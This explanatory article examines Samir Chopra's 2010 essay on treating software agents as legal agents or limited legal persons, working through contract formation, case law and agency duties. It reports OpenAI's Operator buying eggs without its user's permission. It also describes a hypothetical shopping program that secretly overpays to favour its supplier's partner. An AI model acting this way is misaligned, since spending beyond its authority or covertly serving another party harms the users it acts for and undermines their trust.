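# Samir Chopra's "Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?" (Communications of the ACM, 2010)

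## The essay, its author and its readers

*Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?* is an essay by the philosopher Samir Chopra about how the law should treat computer programs that act for people without step-by-step supervision. It appeared in August 2010 as a Viewpoint, or opinion piece, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for people in computing. The essay is on pages 38 to 40 of volume 53, number 8.

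Chopra calls these programs artificial agents. He proposes that the law treat them much as it treats sales clerks, whose deals count as their employer's when made within the limits of the job. He also thinks that some programs might one day become legal persons in a limited sense, as companies already are, but he would wait until programs play a larger part in social life. His reason for both changes is that they would serve human beings. His argument does not depend on a program being conscious or having interests of its own.

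### A programmer turned philosopher

Before he wrote about the law of programs, Chopra wrote software for electronic voice and data switches at AT&T's Bell Labs. In Clarion's *Rethinking the Machine*, a 2012 interview in the newspaper of the faculty union at the City University of New York (CUNY), he recalls that he found the routine of that job dispiriting and left to study the philosophy of science at CUNY. He holds a degree in mathematical statistics from Delhi and a master's in computer science from New Jersey, and he finished his doctorate in philosophy in 2000, according to the biography in IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human*, a page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In 2004 he was working in the computer science department of Brooklyn College, and he later became a professor of philosophy at the college.

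Chopra wrote the essay alone, but much of the thinking behind it is joint work with Laurence White, a lawyer who in 2004 was at the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. In *Artificial Agents*, a 2004 paper for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Chopra and White compared five ways of explaining how a program can make a contract for somebody. These ranged from the mere-tool view, which treats a program as only an instrument and everything it does as the act of its operator, to treating the program as a legal person. They concluded that contracts alone were not a sufficient reason to make programs legal persons, and they expected the mere-tool view to survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice".

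Six years later Chopra was more willing to give up that view. In the essay he argues that it fails once programs settle terms that their users never review, and he recommends treating programs as legal agents, which he cautiously calls "one possible solution".

Chopra's web page on this work, *The Law of Artificial Agents*, lists two more conference papers from the years in between, one from 2005 on when a program's knowledge counts as that of the company behind it, and one from 2007 on privacy and whether Google reads its users' email. The full theory followed in 2011 in Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which has chapters on agency, contracts, knowledge, liability for harm, and personhood. The essay cites the book as "to be published" and reads in places like a summary of it, with one paragraph giving a sentence or two each to contracts, knowledge and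 liability.

### The legal vocabulary

Computer scientists use "agent" for a program that acts with some independence, whereas lawyers use it for someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so. When a purchasing manager orders steel for a factory, the manager is the agent and the company that owns the factory is the principal. The manager's authority is the range of acts by which he or she can bind the company. When a legal rule counts the agent's acts or knowledge as the principal's own, lawyers call this attribution. Chopra proposes that some of the programs computer scientists call agents should also be agents in law.

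When a customer types an order into a shop's website, the program that receives it acts for the shop, so the shop is its principal and the customer is a third party. Chopra and White preferred the word "operator" to "user" because "user" might suggest the customer.

A legal person, in their definition, is an entity that is the subject of legal rights and obligations. Typically it can own property, and sue and be sued in its own name. It need not be human, and legal persons do not all have the same rights: a child cannot marry, and a company cannot vote. Chopra can therefore speak of *limited* legal personhood without contradiction. For example, a legislature could let a program hold money and make it answerable for debts, without giving it any other rights or obligations.

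Legal rights also differ from moral ones. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* uses animals and organisations as examples. People commonly think animals have moral rights because they can suffer and be wronged. Organisations have legal rights, such as the right to own property and enter into contracts, though nobody thinks a company suffers. A being has moral status when its interests count for their own sake, but a legislature can give legal rights to something without moral status.

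### The argument in outline

Chopra starts from what programs were already doing in 2010. They worked without human supervision, learned, and could do things that their makers or users might not anticipate. He means only this by "autonomous" and leaves aside the philosophical dispute about the word. He grants that the programs remain "just programmed entities".

Kant used "autonomy" in a much stronger sense, in which an autonomous being gives itself the law it follows. Florian Gros, Catherine Tessier and Thierry Pichevin discuss the difference in a paper on armed robots in Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (2012). They write that robots have autonomy of means but not of ends, because people set the goals and the machine only works out how to reach them. Chopra's argument needs only autonomy of means, which a shopping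 program has if it can negotiate a price, even though a person gave it the task of shopping.

Chopra treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and in a footnote he credits Jim Cunningham with the observation that even a web server has some. He would give legal agency to "appropriately sophisticated" programs but does not say how sophisticated a program must be, so a legislator who took up the proposal would have to decide where to set the threshold.

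Lawyers have settled ways of asking what rights citizens have, when they are liable, what they knew, and which responsibilities they can bear. Chopra thinks that the same questions now arise for artificial agents and that the law has no settled starting point for answering them. His evidence is the contracting problem. If two programs agree on terms of sale that neither the buyer nor the seller ever sees, it is hard to explain how the buyer and the seller came to agree.

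Legal agency would fill the gap by giving the program authority to make certain contracts that bind the company or person it acts for. Chopra likes this solution partly because courts have already worked out many rules about principals and agents. Those rules protect both the principal and the outsiders who deal with the agent.

Finally, Chopra argues that if programs come to play a large enough role in society, the best strategy may be to grant them "some form of limited legal personhood". He points to corporations, which are legal persons but not human. He adds that programs have "a long way to go" before anyone could regard them as persons in the philosophical sense. Because programs spread across national borders, he also calls for an international legal framework.

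These claims are partly independent. A reader can accept that programs should be legal agents and still reject personhood for them, now or ever. The weakest inference is the one from the contracting problem to legal agency, because a gap in the law does not show which of several remedies is right. Chopra mentions that scholars have proposed others, but he has little room to compare them in three pages, and he admits in a footnote that his account of the problem is "considerably oversimplified". The 2004 paper compares the remedies more fully.

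### Writing for programmers

The ACM had over 100,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2012, according to Bart Kamphorst, a philosopher at Utrecht. Chopra writes for these members and assumes they have no legal training. He quotes a standard statement of what a contract requires before applying it, explains agency by comparing the program with a company's human staff, and leaves most of the scholarly literature to seven endnotes.

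Chopra expects the word "rights" to suggest civil rights for robots or robots on trial for crimes, and early in the essay he dismisses these ideas as fanciful science fiction. His own examples are ordinary: "my shopping bot" buying something at a website, programs that process credit card or visa applications, and TIERS, a computer system used by the state of Texas.

Chopra gives programmers no instructions, however. He does not advise them to record what a program negotiated, cap what it may spend, or make it disclose whom it is acting for. Even the remark that designers have a stake in the question comes from the earlier paper, where Chopra and White call theorising in this area "of crucial importance" to the designers of artificial agents. They reasoned that designers would have to ask whether their programs were autonomous enough to warrant legal rights.

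The same paper links code and law in a more practical way. Chopra and White define a program's authority as the range of contracts that it has both the means and the instructions or permission to conclude, so whoever sets a program's permissions also helps to set the legal limits of what it can do for its principal. Engineers could use that idea, but Chopra left it out of his essay for *Communications*.

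Kamphorst's paper in the 2012 workshop proceedings is an example of design advice on a related question. He begins with the ACM's code of ethics and ends with four guidelines for people who build systems that take over control from their users. One of them is that a user validly hands over control only if the system offers a reliable and timely way to take it back. Kamphorst does not cite Chopra, and he explicitly declines to speak of rights for programs.

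### A title about rights

"Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?" contains very little argument for machine rights, despite its title. Chopra writes that in making a program a legal agent, "we are not so much granting rights to programs" as protecting the people who use and deal with them. The line under the title is also about changing the law "to better address human interests".

Chopra uses the word "right" loosely when he applies it to legal agency, which a lawyer would more often call a power. The agent can change what its principal owes to others and what others owe to the principal, but it acquires nothing for itself. A program with this status could bind a company to deliver a thousand chairs, but it would have no claim to wages and no ground for objecting if the company switched it off. Personhood could bring fuller rights, such as the right to own property or to sue. Chopra would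 grant even those for the sake of human commerce and convenience.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality and artificial intelligence, calls this reasoning the instrumental rationale, which treats personhood as a useful legal fiction that simplifies responsibility and trade. Chopra's second reason concerns coherence. Programs might become so involved in social and legal institutions that people could make sense of the programs' role only by changing their legal status. This reason is also based on what programs do among people, and it gives them no moral status.

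Chopra has gone further elsewhere. The 2004 paper ends by suggesting that, in a society where programs held great executive power, denying them personhood would be at best "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". In the abstract of a 2013 talk at Yale, published by the IEET, he suggests that "perhaps even moral and metaphysical personhood" is conceptually possible for programs. He was milder in *Communications*, assuring readers that legal agency would protect their interests without diminishing "our sense of ourselves".

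### Responses

Direct responses to the essay are hard to find. Its page on the magazine's website shows no reader comments. The bibliography site researchr lists no works that cite the essay, but it counts only citations in its own records, so this is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

The book drew much more attention than the essay. In February 2012 the law blog Concurring Opinions held an online symposium on it. While the symposium was under way, Chopra observed in *Artificial Agents and the Law* that most of the early contributors had focused on the speculative chapter on personhood and passed over the incremental proposals. Ryan Calo, a participant, criticised the book's use of the intentional stance, which explains what a thing does as if it had beliefs and aims. In *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*, Chopra (2012) rejected the criticism as a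 misreading. The objection does not apply directly to the essay, because Chopra never mentions the intentional stance there.

An objection from a talk at Bard College that month does apply to the essay, although it too was a response to the book. The audience included computer scientists, and in another post titled *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra (2012) lists the questions he had come to expect by then. One was why the law should not simply hold a program's designers or deployers responsible for everything it does. If that answer is adequate, legal agency is hardly needed, so Chopra's case in the essay depends on showing that programs cannot always be treated as mere tools. He tries to show this with the example of an online purchase.

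## A shopping program buys something: is there a contract?

In his main example in *Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, Chopra's shopping program negotiates with a program that runs a website and buys something for him. He asks whether a binding contract exists between him and the company behind the website. Most people would say yes, since the goods arrive and somebody has to pay for them. Chopra argues that this answer does not follow easily from the usual definition of a contract.

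### What a contract requires

Chopra takes his definition of a contract from *Halsbury's Laws of England*, a standard legal encyclopedia. A contract needs at least two separate parties, who must agree on the terms and intend their promises to be legally enforceable. Each must also give something of value, called consideration, in return for the other's promise.

The requirement of consideration is met, because the buyer gives money and the seller gives goods. The requirement of two parties is harder to meet. The programs settled the terms, but neither can be a party because neither is a legal person. The only possible parties are Chopra and the company, and neither of them negotiated. This makes the other two requirements, agreement and an intention to enter a contract, hard to meet as well. Chopra can hardly have agreed to a price he never saw, and it is unclear how he could have intended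 to enter a contract he did not know about.

If a buyer must intend each contract separately, a purchase by an unsupervised program does not meet the requirement of intent. Chopra assumes this stricter reading, since he writes of awareness of "the particular contract". Legislatures and courts have mostly preferred a looser reading, under which the buyer need only intend to honour whatever the program buys, and she formed that intention when she switched it on.

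### Why Chopra rejects the mere-tool view

The mere-tool view explains the contract easily by treating the program's order as the buyer's order. Chopra thinks this explanation is weak when the two sides have not agreed in advance how their programs will deal with each other or on what terms, when no human reviews the result, and when the programs can determine the terms themselves. A program may then agree to a deal that its principal would have refused. A negotiating program helps to make the offer, unlike a telephone, which carries an offer that somebody has already made. Chopra therefore calls the program "the means by which the contract offer is constituted".

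This difference is real, but a defender of the mere-tool view can accept that programs settle terms and still insist that the buyer pay. People often have to pay for what their tools do, even when they did not foresee it. If the timer on a garden sprinkler sticks, the householder still has to pay for the water.

To answer that defender, Chopra would have to show that making the buyer pay is a bad rule. He and White had already given a reason in 2004, which was that the mere-tool view binds the principal to everything the program does, including its mistakes, and so is stricter than the rule for human agents. They expected this rule to become unjust and economically inefficient when a program's erratic behaviour caused the loss. They thought the programs of the time had too little autonomy for the problem to show. This argument is better than the one in the essay because it addresses who should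 pay.

### Five explanations of one purchase

Suppose a buyer tells a program to buy an office chair for at most $500. The program bargains with a shop's program and pays $480, a normal price for that chair. A month later she gives the same instruction, and the program pays $4,800 for the same model. The shop does not know about her limit, and no human looks at either order before the chair arrives.

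On the mere-tool view, the first of Chopra and White's five explanations, both orders are simply the buyer's own.

Chopra and White's second explanation is a standing offer to the world. A company that runs a competition makes an offer to everybody, and people accept it by entering. Chopra and White apply the idea to a seller's website, which they compare to a vending machine, but it can also apply to a buyer. She offers to honour the purchases her program makes, and a shop accepts by dealing with the program. They suggest that the offer does not cover terms the other side could not reasonably believe she would agree to.

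The third is the objective theory of intention, which is dominant in United States law. Under this theory, a person's intention depends on what her words and conduct gave the other side reason to believe, not on her private thoughts. A buyer who sends out a purchasing program gives shops reason to believe that she will pay for what it orders, at least when the order is sensible.

The fourth explanation treats the program as the buyer's legal agent. Its purchases bind her if they fall within its authority, which here is limited to $500. They also bind her if they fall within its apparent authority, which is any wider authority she has let the shop believe it has. The fifth explanation also makes the program a legal person, so the shop could sue it for exceeding its authority.

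The $480 purchase binds the buyer under all five. The results for the $4,800 purchase differ:

| Explanation | Does the purchase bind the buyer? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Yes | The buyer, who may be able to recover it from the program's designer |
| Standing offer | Not if the shop could not reasonably believe she would assent | The shop |
| Objective theory | Not if the shop could not reasonably believe she would assent | The shop |
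| Legal agency | Not unless the program had apparent authority | The shop, which may have a claim against the designer |
| Personhood | Not unless the program had apparent authority | The program if it has money, and otherwise the shop |

The buyer stands to lose much more than the shop. She has overpaid by $4,320 if the purchase binds her, whereas the shop has to take back the chair, pay for the delivery and give up a windfall if it doesn't. That is a reason to undo the sale, though it would be weaker if the shop had spent $4,000 building the chair to order. Chopra and White leave it to the economics of law to determine who can, in general, bear such risks most efficiently.

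The table does not show how the theories differ on a smaller overspend. Suppose the program had paid $520. The standing offer and the objective theory both bind the buyer, because no shop could have known that anything was wrong. Legal agency may not, because it starts from what the buyer told her program rather than how the purchase looks to the shop, and the program has still broken its $500 limit. Unless the shop can show apparent authority, it loses the sale because of an instruction it could not have seen.

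Making the program a legal person would add little in any of these cases. The shop would gain only the right to sue the program, and that right is worth no more than what the program owns. Chopra and White add that people seldom rely on the equivalent right against human agents. Since the other explanations can account for the contract, they see no need for personhood on this ground alone.

### Autonomous or erratic

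In the essay, Chopra counts unforeseen behaviour as part of autonomy. Chopra and White had been more careful, distinguishing autonomous behaviour from erratic behaviour. Their example of autonomy was a good employee, who makes decisions without consulting the boss but stays within known limits. A program that compares twenty shops and bargains one down to $480 is autonomous in this sense, while the $4,800 purchase is erratic. The buyer does not know about the $480 deal when the program makes it, but she knows roughly what sort of deal it will be.

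Chopra and White distinguished autonomous programs from erratic ones to answer a scholar who thought that the standing offer and the objective theory both fail once programs act autonomously, because nobody can assent to terms they don't know and can't predict. They replied that both explanations still work for an autonomous program and fail only when it becomes erratic.

Their reply creates a difficulty for the essay, because if ordinary contract law can handle a program that is autonomous but well behaved, autonomy alone does not require the law to treat programs as legal agents. In 2004 Chopra and White had a more modest reason for considering legal agency. The law of agency already covers people who make contracts on behalf of others, so it is the natural place to look for a rule about programs. Chopra's 2010 essay leaves out the distinction between autonomous and erratic programs, which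 makes his case for agency look stronger than it is.

The line between autonomous and erratic behavior is also less clear than the example of the employee suggests. It depends on whose expectations we use, and the buyer and the shop expect different things. A $520 purchase exceeds the buyer's limit, but to the shop it is an ordinary sale.

### Was the law unclear in 2010?

In an endnote, Chopra says that neither the texts of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) nor national legislation such as UCITA had brought clarity. UCITA is an American model statute on contracts for software and information. He does not mention the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, another American model statute, which covers ordinary sales of goods and fits his example almost exactly.

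Section 14 of that act allows two programs to form a contract for their principals. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), they can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions or the resulting terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The drafters regarded the program as a tool and held that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt.

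English law, whose encyclopedia Chopra quotes, had also developed before his 2010 essay. In 2007, the English High Court held that an insurance policy sold automatically by software bound the insurer even if the insurer did not yet know about it, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's account in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The insurers had set the criteria in advance, however, so the decision does not cover programs that negotiate.

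Article 12 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts contains a similar rule that a contract made by programs is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The convention would have been little help to Chopra's shopping program, because it does not cover purchases for personal or household use and, although adopted in 2005, came into force only on 1 March 2013, according to UNCITRAL.

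UNCITRAL had rejected the comparison at the centre of Chopra's proposal before he wrote the essay, and he does not discuss its reasons. In the *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006), UNCITRAL's secretariat reports the commission's view that the analogy between an automated system and a sales agent "was not appropriate", and that, as a general principle, the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should be responsible for its messages. The note leaves questions of agency to rules outside the convention, so a country could still adopt Chopra's idea.

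The law, at least in the United States, was clearer than Chopra suggested about whether a contract exists, but much less clear about who should bear the cost of a bad one. The American act lets a person cancel an order if she makes a typing error on a website, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, and the site gave her no chance to correct it. She must promptly report the error, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. When the program makes the error, the act leaves the matter to any security procedure the parties had agreed on, their contract and the ordinary law of mistake. The buyer of the $4,800 chair would be unlikely to avoid paying by arguing that nobody agreed to the contract, so she would need a different argument.

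### A trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a much worse bargain than the chair. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where a company called B2C2 used a program to trade. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the number of orders fell.

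On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, accepting B2C2's offers of about 10 bitcoin per ether when the market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

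Nobody on either side had known about the trades or their terms in advance. The majority held that this did not prevent a contract, then asked whether a mistake could undo it. A court can sometimes release a party who was mistaken about the terms if the other side knew of the mistake, but here no human on the other side was watching the trades. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake.

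The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback price. It kept the software running when there were too few other orders to calculate a price from, and it protected B2C2 if somebody accepted. The trial judge found no sinister motive, and the majority agreed. They added that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

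Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. He thought the answer was plain because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The buyer of the $4,800 chair would probably have to pay under the majority's test, unless the shop's programmer had set the price to catch faulty programs. Under Mance's test, she would not have to pay if any sensible shopkeeper could see at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance's test is close to the limit that Chopra and White had proposed for erratic behaviour, and it suits programs better because a programmer can rarely foresee the particular accident. The majority's test can therefore let a party keep an absurd profit because nobody had thought of the error beforehand.

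The ruling may not extend to the programs Chopra had in mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and the majority relied on this when they traced its behaviour to Boonen. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". If a program has learned its pricing from experience, it is harder to show that its programmer had the relevant knowledge.

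### The 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, does cover programs that are not deterministic. It is a template for national legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract can be valid without human review. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action by an automated system counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

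UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools without legal personality. It explains that article 7 determines which person an action is attributed to, but that person's liability depends on other law. The guide's starting point is that a business using a system bears the risk of its output.

Article 8 softens this rule, but it is optional. It would prevent the shop from relying on the $4,800 order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the order and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She has a good case at ten times the normal price but almost none at $520, because nothing about that order would warn the shop. The result is much the same as under the objective theory, without the program having to become a legal agent. A buyer might lose this protection if she had good reason to know that her program sometimes ignored spending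 limits.

Work on such rules has continued in Europe, where the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for dealings between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the institute had not approved their draft of May 2026.

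### A dozen eggs

In 2025 Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, bought a dozen eggs without its user's permission. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post writer who was trying it out, had given it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the price as $31.43 after taxes and fees. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was working on stricter requirements for confirming purchases.

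Fowler had asked the program to find eggs and had not expressly permitted it to spend money. The seller had no obvious way of knowing this, because the order came through Fowler's own account and at the asking price. The eggs therefore resemble the $520 chair more than the $4,800 one. Under the mere-tool view, Fowler would have to pay, and the same is probably true under the objective theory. Article 8 probably wouldn't help him. Legal agency might, but the seller could reply that a program with access to Fowler's account appeared to have authority to use it.

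A human assistant who overspent might have to make up the difference. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 but spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it. Operator cannot owe Fowler anything, so if the sale stands, he must bear the cost or try to recover it from OpenAI.

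## A company's program as its legal agent

In *Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, Chopra's own answer to the contracting problem is to treat a company's program as its legal agent, like the staff who deal with its customers. Suppose a furniture shop's website has a chat program that answers questions and takes orders, and the shop has set it to give discounts of up to 10 per cent. If the law treated the program as the shop's agent, a sale within its authority would be the shop's sale, and the shop could be treated as knowing what customers told the program. The ordinary rules on a principal's liability for its agents would also apply.

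### How far its authority goes

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to do so. The shop's program has actual authority to give a discount of 8 per cent.

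Nobody can write instructions for everything, so actual authority also includes whatever the instructions imply. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who must send a document by overnight mail and may choose the service if the instructions don't name one. Similarly, a program that arranges deliveries could presumably agree to a Tuesday morning without specific permission.

A definition that depends on belief is a poor fit for a program. Chopra and White's 2004 definition, which looks at what a program has the means and permission to do, avoids this problem for written limits such as the 10 per cent limit. It helps less with implied authority, because no setting in the program records it. A court would have to ask what a sensible clerk in the program's position would have understood.

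Customers cannot see the program's settings, so they depend on its apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority only if an outsider reasonably believes it has authority and that belief comes from something the principal did. Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes two cases that show the limits of apparent authority. In 2006 a railway company tried to recover $115,757.36 for scrap railcars after the buyer's cheque bounced. It sued a firm whose domain name appeared in the buyer's email address. The court held that an email address shows some connection with a firm but no authority to buy railcars for it.

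In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's company engaged singers to demonstrate its recordings. The company had told its agent to make their pay depend on the takings of each recital, but he hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The singers won because the company had put him in a position where no singer would suspect such a limit on his authority. A chat program on a shop's own website resembles Edison's agent more than the man with the email address. The shop would have to honour the program's offer of 15 per cent off a chair, but not an offer to sell its delivery van for a dollar, because no customer could reasonably believe that the program had authority to make that offer.

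### When the program exceeds its authority

Chopra says that a program's acts outside its authority would not count as the company's. This protects the company, but it can leave outsiders worse off than if the law treated the program as a mere tool. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, whose user bears the consequences of a malfunction, even an unforeseen one. She contrasts this with an employee's "frolic", a legal term for a private excursion during which the employer is not liable for the harm the employee does.

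Suppose the chat program, unprompted, posts on a review site that a customer is a thief. If a clerk did this out of personal spite, the shop could argue that the post had nothing to do with the job, and the customer could sue the clerk instead. The shop can't argue this when the program is only its instrument. If the program were a legal agent, the shop could make the argument, but the customer would have no one else to sue.

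The same gap appears in contracts. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent implicitly promises outsiders that he or she has the authority claimed. An outsider who loses money because that promise was false can sue the human agent, but a program has no assets to pay damages with.

Chopra writes that without legal agency "neither third parties nor principals are adequately protected". He is right that legal agency would do more for third parties and principals than for the program. His claim about third parties is weaker, because they would gain only if courts now let companies deny responsibility for their programs. Seng and Tan's *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (2021) argues that legal agency is unnecessary because the user of an instrument is already responsible for it.

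In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot had said he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to somebody who reasonably relies on it.

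The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as a legal agent. If it had done so, Moffatt would probably still have won, because passengers can reasonably expect an airline's own website to describe its fares correctly. The decision suggests that a company's customers can get a remedy under existing law, but it is modest evidence because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and the chatbot had misdescribed a fixed policy without negotiating anything.

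A better argument for Chopra's rule is that a company should owe the same whether it uses a clerk or a program. Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from how principals answer for their agents and conclude that people who use AI should be responsible for the risks it creates. Chopra's proposal would achieve equal treatment for contracts. To achieve it for harm as well, a legislature would have to make the company pay when a customer could have sued the clerk, had it used one.

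### What the program learns

Legal agency would make more difference to what a company legally counts as knowing. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chat program that a leg of her new chair snapped when she sat on it, and no employee reads the conversation. The shop goes on selling the chair, and another buyer falls and breaks a wrist. If the first customer had told a clerk whose job was to take complaints, a court could treat the clerk's knowledge as the shop's. It could do the same with the program's information if the program were the shop's legal agent. The answer is less definite if the program is a mere tool, because a shop is responsible for what its tools do but doesn't necessarily know everything they have recorded.

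Chopra developed this point in a 2014 article in The Nation, "Computer Programs Are People, Too." He argued against what he called the Google defense, the claim that nobody has invaded your privacy if only a program has read your email. He found it in Google's answers to questions about Gmail and in the US National Security Agency's 2013 statements about surveillance. Federal prosecutors had used it as early as 1995, after they scanned all the email on Harvard's network to find a hacker.

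His answer depends on a practical test of knowledge. A program knows something if it can use the information, just as a person who opens a safe shows that he knows the combination. Google's program used the contents of emails to choose advertisements, so by this test it knew what they contained. If the program was Google's legal agent, Google knew too. The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept electronic communications and to use or disclose their contents. On Chopra's reading, Google intercepted the emails by scanning them, then used their contents to choose advertisements, knowing how it had obtained them.

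Chopra weakens his own case for a new status by saying that existing privacy laws would clearly apply if courts "simply" treated a program's actions as those of the company that deploys it. Treating the program as a mere tool already has that effect. He also thought that a privacy group had "a perfectly good case" against Gmail in 2004, and that legal agency would merely have strengthened it. Unlike the mere-tool view, legal agency would also attribute to the company the knowledge that some of these laws require, but a legislature could get the same result by passing a law that treats a company as knowing whatever its programs can find and use.

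A friend of Chopra's, whom he calls JW, objected that being read by a program is less intrusive than being read by a person. Courts treat a sniff by a police dog as less serious than an officer's search of a suitcase. JW argued that people are troubled by what the dog's handler learns, and that a dog that raised the alarm with no officer present wouldn't trouble anyone much.

In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, Chopra replied that a program, unlike a dog, can act on what it finds without telling anyone. A bank's program may decide that a customer's purchases look risky and block her credit card. She then cannot buy anything online, although no employee has looked at her account. This is a good reply for programs that block cards or close accounts, but it is less convincing for a program that only chooses an advertisement, which has little effect on the reader. The reply also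 leaves open whether the law should restrict the reading or the blocking. Chopra and White had already said in the abstract of their 2007 paper, *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, that the important point is what a program is "both able and empowered to do" with the information.

In the same reply, Chopra corrected an impression that the article's title had given. His argument did not require programs to become people, because "plain old legal agency without legal personhood will do just fine". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue similarly that attribution through agency gives the practical results people want from personhood, without its moral implications.

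### An agent that is not a person

The Restatement is an obstacle to this solution. It requires an agent to be a person, which under section 1.04 may be a human being, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under the official comment, computer programs can be neither principals nor agents, as Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. DeMott takes the same view in her article, but she was the Restatement's reporter, or chief drafter, so hers is not an independent opinion.

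Powell points out that the comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". He thinks the drafters had in mind simple automated systems, which follow fixed rules in predictable settings. He would treat systems with more autonomy as persons for the purposes of agency law. Chopra prefers to drop the requirement that an agent be a person. He notes that slaves in ancient Rome made contracts for their masters although the law did not regard them as persons.

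The Roman example shows that a legal system can separate the power to bind somebody else from the capacity to hold rights, but not that this would work for programs. A slave was a human being who could understand an order, ask what it meant and fear the consequences of disobeying. Chopra also concedes that people might be uncomfortable enough with giving programs such a status to want to make them legal persons. He sees some use in that, since he thinks it might be preferable for the law to change in stages.

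The example also counts against Chopra's remark in his 2010 essay that once a program is a legal agent, "unlike a car, a program is neither a thing nor a tool". Roman law treated the slave who made contracts as his master's property, and a shop would likewise still own its chat program and could copy, sell or delete it. Ships are also a counterexample, since they are plainly things and yet, as DeMott mentions, maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable. The new status would change the legal effect of the program's acts for the shop and its customers, and Chopra's proposal requires only that change.

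### Consent, loyalty and punishment

Even if the law allowed agents that are not persons, programs would still lack much of what agency law expects of an agent. The Restatement requires the agent to consent to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and Riedl and Desai observe that software does not agree to anything. This hardly matters to the shop's customer, since her dispute is with the shop and depends on whether the shop gave the program authority. The consent requirement mainly protects human agents, who would otherwise have duties they had never accepted.

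The duty of loyalty is harder to dispense with. An agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not secretly serve someone else. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks a shopping program for an item under $500. The program finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that supplies the program has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user stays within her budget and may never learn that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

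*AI Agents are not ready* raises a more general form of the problem, which is that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all help determine what such a program does, so its principal may be unclear. It also argues that programs cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The objection is strongest against shopping assistants that a platform lends to the public. The furniture shop's program is an easier case, because customers can see whose website it is on and should not expect it to be loyal to them. For a shopping assistant, a legislature could place the duty of loyalty on the company that supplies the program, since the company can fulfil that duty and pay damages.

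The law also deters misconduct by human agents by making them pay for it and, in serious cases, prosecuting them, but neither threat works on a program. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on them.

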